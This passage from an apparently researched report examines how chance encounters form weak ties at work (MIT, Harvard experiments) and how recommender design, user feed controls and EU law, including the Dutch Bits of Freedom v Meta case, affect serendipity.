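The clearest drop in new weak ties was between people in different labs whose offices were within 150 metres of each other. Changes at longer distances were not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if chance encounters create weak ties, because people in neighbouring labs don't work together but often pass in the corridor. However, they may also attend the same planned seminars, which the campus closure also stopped.

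Email is an imperfect measure of these relationships. New weak ties within the same lab increased, perhaps because people started emailing questions that they used to ask in person. The long-term effect on new ties is uncertain, since the estimate for the whole period ranges from a loss of about 11,600 to a gain of about 5,700. Unlike at Microsoft, the number of connections between different units did not change significantly.

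MIT reopened its campus in September 2021, though many labs limited people to three days a week on site. The number of weak ties rose more sharply than at the start of the previous autumn's semester, and a larger share of the new ones were between people with nearby offices. But the total number of new weak ties was no higher than Carmody and colleagues would have predicted without the reopening. In their simulation, weak ties recover completely once everyone returns full time, but this adds little evidence because they built the simulation on the assumption that working near each other helps people form ties.

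### Meetings that somebody arranged

In 2013, the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to attend a conference talk by Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny and realized that his lab could help improve their models. He had not planned to meet them, but he approached them after the talk, and in 2018 their labs published a joint paper in *Science*.

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) tested whether organizers can make such collaborations more common. In early 2012, 402 researchers attended an event at Harvard on one of three evenings. They had to attend in order to apply for $50,000 grants for work on medical imaging. The organizers randomly assigned them to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where for 90 minutes they took turns standing by a poster about their own idea and walking around to see the others.

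Pairs of researchers in the same room had a 0.28 per cent chance of later applying for a grant together, 75 per cent higher than the 0.16 per cent chance for pairs in different rooms. With 12 rooms of about 33 people, this amounts to roughly eight extra pairs of co-applicants. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to slightly more than a doubling.

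Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so researchers in different rooms could still read about each other's ideas. Those who came on the same evening could also meet during a break. Talking face to face seems to have helped in a way that the booklet did not. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the 90 minutes had about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital.

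In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed the same researchers' publications until 2018. They used electronic badges to record who had stood face to face for at least a minute, and analysed 15,817 pairs of researchers whose badges had both worked. They measured whether people learned from each other by counting how many of one person's earlier research topics appeared for the first time in the other's later papers.

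Sharing a room did not clearly increase this transfer of topics on average, but among pairs who already shared a moderate number of topics, talking raised the share of transferred topics from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent, or about six new topics per scientist. People with very different interests may have struggled to use each other's ideas, and those with nearly identical interests may have had little to learn from each other.

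The effects on joint papers also depended on how similar the researchers' fields were. Lane and colleagues estimate that talking led to 1.2 more joint papers for pairs whose medical fields partly overlapped, but about one fewer for pairs in the same field. Researchers in the same field also cited each other much less after talking, perhaps because they had discovered that they were competitors.

The estimate of 1.2 papers is uncertain. Only about 300 pairs (1.9 per cent) had partly overlapping fields, and only about 80 of those would have shared a room, so a few productive partnerships could change the estimate a lot. Lane and colleagues also inferred the effect of talking from the effect of sharing a room, which magnifies any random difference between the rooms.

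Still, the follow-up suggests that early results could mislead anyone designing a tool to match colleagues. Boudreau and colleagues found that sharing a room increased joint grant applications, especially among researchers in the same clinical area. A company that judged its matches after a month might therefore favour people in the same field, although those pairs did worse over six years. Short tests of recommenders can mislead companies in a similar way.

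A single evening is also very different from working next door to someone for years. Catalini (2017), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied longer contact on the Jussieu campus in Paris, where the removal of asbestos forced laboratories to move. Because buildings had to be cleared, labs had much less choice than usual about their neighbours, so they were less likely to have become neighbours because they already wanted to work together. Catalini found that location mattered for collaboration and attributed this largely to the difficulty of finding suitable partners.

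In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy discusses Catalini's work and argues that physical proximity matters a great deal for starting a working relationship but much less for continuing one. The MIT emails fit this argument, since new weak ties fell about six times as much in percentage terms as weak ties overall. If Clancy is right, a scheduler does less harm when it replaces a routine meeting between old colleagues than when it removes an occasion where strangers would have met.

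### Interruptions and absent colleagues

An unplanned chat that one person enjoys may also interrupt another's work. In *Is working from home the new workplace panacea?*, an interview study from the pandemic, most participants said they got more done at home. One complained that in an open-plan office somebody was always on the phone, chatting or asking a question. But participants missed being able to walk over to a colleague and get an immediate answer.

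Uninterrupted time might also produce better ideas. *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* points out that people may concentrate more easily at home, but that random interactions, which can also lead to innovation, become nearly impossible. It calls the evidence on both effects very limited.

Studies of productivity don't settle which effect is larger. *Experienced teammates increase productivity in remote work* cites a randomized trial at a Chinese call centre in which working from home raised productivity by around 13 per cent, and other studies that found productivity fell by 12 to 20 per cent. Call-centre staff probably need few ideas from other departments, so working alone would harm their work less than a research scientist's.

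People who work in the building also benefit more from chance meetings. At MIT, being on campus seemed to benefit mainly people whose offices were close together. The Microsoft researchers worry that employees who spend less time in person with their managers could get fewer promotions. Someone who works from home to look after a child misses both useful gossip and chances to impress their manager.

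Arranged meetings can reach some of these people. The Harvard event drew on a medical school with 17 affiliated hospitals and research institutes, one of them about three miles from the main medical campus, so most of the people who came could not have met in a corridor. Any two who came on the same evening had the same chance of being in the same room, however far apart they worked.

### What schedulers might change

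The case against schedulers is an inference from related changes such as remote work. Remote work removed shared corridors and lunches all at once, whereas a scheduler in a busy office might remove a few twenty-minute gaps between meetings. The scheduler's effect on weak ties is therefore likely much smaller than the effects of remote work at Microsoft and MIT.

AI assistants could remove more contact if they attend meetings for people or replace meetings with summaries. Someone who only reads the summary misses the conversation on the way out, another thing people value that the assistant's objective leaves out. But they also gain an hour, which they could spend having lunch with someone from another department.

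The Microsoft researchers suggest online drop-in rooms, virtual spaces for small talk before and after meetings, and weekly time for building relationships, but they say they know of no strong causal studies of ways to strengthen weak ties. They warn that workplace tools which recommend content by engagement could make people focus even more on their closest colleagues, whose posts they are most likely to click on.

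Some companies use software to pair colleagues for "coffee chats". The Harvard experiment is the closest evidence on whether such matches lead people to work together, but its 75 per cent increase is a poor guide to how large the effect of coffee chats would be. The Harvard researchers had a common subject, posters to discuss and the prospect of a grant, while an engineer and an accountant matched at random may have none of these. They could still enjoy the conversation, as the London commuters did, even if they never work together.

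A scheduler could also increase chance contact by getting people into the office on the same days. If two colleagues each choose three weekdays at random, they will share 1.8 days on average, but a scheduler could raise that to three. The result depends on whose days it aligns. If it brings all the engineers in from Monday to Wednesday and all the sales staff from Wednesday to Friday, members of each team will see each other on all three days, but an engineer and a salesperson will share only Wednesday, less than the average by chance.

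## User controls, interface design and law

A scheduler that brings colleagues in on the same days makes chance meetings more likely without determining who talks to whom. Recommenders can do something similar. A service can keep its ranking algorithm but change the page around it, or let users adjust what they see. The law can also require a service to offer a feed that isn't personalized.

### What surrounds the recommendations

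Smets and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on algorithms, because chance finds also depend on what a page shows and how people can move around it. They draw on a framework by Lennart Björneborn, one of the team, who studied places where people make such finds. These places hold varied things, offer many routes between them and make them easy to notice.

Smets and colleagues list 24 common features that might encourage serendipity. A row that mixes genres puts a western next to a documentary, and a link from a film to its composer gives users another way to browse the catalogue. A long review may slow someone down enough to consider a film they would otherwise have scrolled past. An explanation such as "readers also enjoyed" can give someone a reason to try a book.

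Smets and colleagues acknowledge that the list is a set of hypotheses. They propose testing them by giving people some other task and then asking whether they came across anything interesting, because people who are told to look for surprises no longer find them by chance.

RecField (Oku, 2026) is a web app in which people arrange films on a blank canvas and draw boxes around those that belong together. The app finds what all the films in a box have in common, such as a genre, director or studio, and lists other films that share it. A box of Studio Ghibli films might produce one list for the director Hayao Miyazaki and another for the composer Joe Hisaishi.

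Oku recruited 57 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned them to use RecField with or without these lists. They spent about ten minutes organizing films they had seen or wanted to see, marked favourites along the way, and rated up to five of them. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement about the favourite | With lists | Without lists |
|---|---|---|
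| Seeing it here made me want to watch it | 4.02 | 3.61 |
| It broadened my preferences | 3.16 | 2.61 |
| I am glad I discovered it | 3.63 | 3.32 |
| I would not normally have found it | 2.07 | 1.80 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Ratings of the whole app did not differ significantly either, although people with the lists agreed somewhat more that they came across unexpected films by chance (3.59 against 3.07).

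In the group with lists, only 15 of the 108 favourites rated came from the lists. The other 93 scored almost the same as the group's average on both significant statements. Oku suggests that the lists worked indirectly, by reminding people of related films or prompting them to search. If so, a company that counts clicks on recommendations would miss most of the benefit.

But Oku did not trace what people saw before they chose each favourite, so the two groups may have differed by chance. Oku also treated multiple ratings from the same person as independent, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

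The experiment also does little to test the argument about layout. Because both groups used the canvas, Oku could measure what recommendations add to a spatial layout, but not whether a spatial layout produces more finds than an ordinary list.

### A slider for variety

In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023), Sun, Akella and colleagues tested whether people will adjust the variety of their recommendations themselves. They began by interviewing 17 regular MovieLens users. Of the 16 who discussed being pigeonholed by overly narrow recommendations, 12 had felt it, but six of the ten who gave an opinion about being pigeonholed were neutral. Ten of the 17 wanted films they had never heard of but would enjoy. Among the possible new features the researchers described, a row of broader recommendations and a slider for adjusting breadth were some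 of the most popular.

They then built both and, for six weeks in late 2022, randomly assigned 1,859 active users to the existing homepage, one with a broad row added, or one with a row and a slider. They had sorted the films into 24 clusters by content. At the slider's highest level, each page of 24 films had one from every cluster, while at the lowest, all the films came from five similar clusters. The broad row always used the highest level, and the slider started at level 3, the middle level.

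People rarely used the slider. Those with varied viewing histories used it 0.93 times on average. Those with narrower histories used it 0.67 times, so at least a third of them never used it. One reason for the low use may be that people had to open a separate page to find the slider.

Many users ignored the slider, although the feature appealed to people in interviews. This low use does not show that users were indifferent to variety, because adjusting a slider takes effort and the starting level may have suited them. Sun and colleagues did not compare each person's stated wishes with their use of the slider.

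The new designs did seem to bring people back more often. Among people with narrower histories, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month during the trial, compared with 5.7 for those with the old homepage. Both groups given new designs also logged in more than the old-homepage group over the next three months, after the researchers had removed the designs. But the films people rated were about equally varied in all three groups, so the extra visits do not seem to have broadened what they watched.

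Among people with varied histories, those who had seen the broad row went on to add fewer films to their wishlists per visit (0.52 versus 0.88). The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

One user complained that the broad row was full of films with predicted ratings below 3 out of 5, which they would rather skip. MovieLens displays these predictions, which may put people off unfamiliar films. Hiding the predictions in that row would be easy to test.

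Sun and colleagues conclude that people would rather receive a varied list than use a slider. Their evidence is thin. Only 152 of the 1,250 people given a new design answered the survey, and average satisfaction was barely higher with the row alone (3.66 against 3.61 among people with varied histories, and 3.44 against 3.32 among the rest). The conclusion is plausible mainly because few people used the slider.

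### Tuning the large feeds

Large platforms have recently added controls that work by topic. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States in December 2025, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). The feature shows people a summary of the interests the system has inferred and lets them type in others. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the company opened it to English-language users worldwide a month later. By June, Instagram was testing shortcuts to it from within the feed (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*).

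Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, reports that Facebook began accepting instructions in users' own words on 13 October 2026. TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters, and lets people refresh their feed.

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with later behaviour. Someone might spend two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it, then want to forget the subject after reassuring results. Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals, so past behaviour could still weaken the effect of a new request.

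Kaplan and colleagues studied a similar conflict on TikTok. They set up accounts to watch videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied the accounts to test different responses from the same viewing history. Marking videos "Not Interested" usually removed more of the topic from the feed than skipping them did, but people have to open the Share menu or press and hold the video to find the option. When the researchers stopped rejecting the topic and had the accounts watch it again, it often came to dominate their feeds, particularly for cooking and fitness.

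That is a sensible response if the user's interest has returned, but it is much less helpful to someone who avoids fitness videos because they cause distress and then watches a few on a bad evening.

Topic controls can make room for serendipity by letting people remove subjects they are tired of. They are less useful for introducing new subjects, because people can only ask for ones they have thought of. A Facebook user could type "surprise me", but the system would still have to predict which surprises they would welcome.

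There is little public evidence on how many people use these controls. Social Media Today, a trade publication, expects few people to use them, and Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research that found that people rarely use such features. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a Georgetown University comparison of platforms' risk assessments with documents from American lawsuits, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use a different kind of control, an optional feature for taking breaks. Topic controls may prove more popular because they are meant to improve the feed rather than reduce the time people spend on it.

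Companies also have mixed motives for making controls effective. According to KGI, TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5 per cent. A control that helped people find something they loved and then close the app could fail such a test.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users some control over recommendations. Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, if they offer several ways of ranking, let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, the use of personal data to infer things such as a person's interests.

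Articles 34 and 35 require the same platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health. The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that these risks can come from a platform's design as well as from particular posts. In July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalized recommendations. A lack of serendipity would be much harder to present as a systemic risk.

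The most important case on feed choice so far comes from the Netherlands. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling, but the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) objected that Instagram hid its version behind a logo and that people who chose such a feed lost direct access to features such as messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed when reopened. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the group and several allies complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom later sued Meta in Amsterdam.

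On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to remember a Dutch user's choice, even after the user closed the app. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if it disobeyed.

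Meta appealed and won a delay until the end of the year, then changed its apps on 6 January 2026. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then, Meta no longer disputed in the appeal that it had broken the law, although it plans to dispute this in separate proceedings. The court did not rule on the missing features, because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim about them.

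Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. After months of testing the apps, Bits of Freedom concluded in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders.

### Less personalization or more serendipity?

The Dutch case was about autonomy and access to information. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports Bits of Freedom's argument that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why. A feed without profiling can address that concern even if users find it dull.

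It is unclear whether the existing options help discovery. CheckFirst's *Understanding Your New Rights Under the EU’s Digital Services Act* lists chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram and a feed of popular videos on TikTok. A chronological feed mostly shows accounts that someone already follows, but it can still surprise them. For example, a former colleague who usually posts about football might write about beekeeping, a post that a ranking model might have hidden. A popular feed includes more strangers, but people are most likely to hear about its videos anyway. In the Taobao experiment, popular products were the most unexpected and the least satisfying.

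Two studies asked TikTok users to reduce personalization. In one, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 people used their normal feed for a week and a less personalized one the next. In the second week, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. Everyone used the feeds in the same order, so some of the change may have come from taking part in the study.

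In a two-week experiment with 612 people in the EU, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025, *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*) found that turning off TikTok's personalization reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political hostility. Participants also felt that the app adapted less to their preferences.

Both studies were mainly about use and well-being, so they are only indirect evidence on serendipity. Users' lower enjoyment of the less personalized feed suggests that it did not give them many welcome surprises. But people who spend less time on TikTok have more time for chance finds elsewhere, and neither study set out to count those finds.

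Article 38 does not require the alternative to be chronological or ranked by popularity. A platform could offer an editor's selection, or a feed that picks a good video from a different subject each time, without profiling anyone. Either would probably do more for serendipity than a list of popular items. But platforms have little reason to build either if the simplest option satisfies the law.

### Is steering people towards surprise paternalistic?

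Critics can object that designing for serendipity overrides people's choices for their own good. If a viewer keeps picking thrillers, a designer who adds documentaries seems to claim to know better. The MovieLens interviews partly support this objection, since several people who felt pigeonholed did not mind, and some found narrow recommendations efficient.

A common argument is that every default influences what people choose, because something has to appear at the top of the screen. A feed ranked by predicted clicks, for example, steers people towards whatever they are likely to click. People also tend to keep default settings. MovieLens users with the slider gave their preferred level as 3.2 on average, close to its starting value of 3. They may have preferred the middle, but they might also have said 4 if the slider had started there.

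This reply refutes the idea that the current feed is neutral, but it doesn't show that a more surprising feed would be better. The best evidence for that would be people choosing the more surprising feed after trying both.

How paternalistic a design is also depends on how easily people can refuse it. A viewer can easily scroll past a labelled row of unfamiliar films. Mixing the same films into every list, with no way to turn them off, would be much harder to defend. The Digital Services Act largely avoids the charge of paternalism because it gives people a choice of feeds, but few may use it. Fabbri notes that the European Commission was still seeking researchers in August 2025 to find out how often people use such settings.

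Modest exploration by default, with a lasting setting to turn it up or down, would answer most of the objection. The setting has to last because turning exploration down is a clear choice. The MovieLens slider, however, returned to level 3 at every login, much as Meta's apps returned to the profiled feed before the Dutch court intervened.
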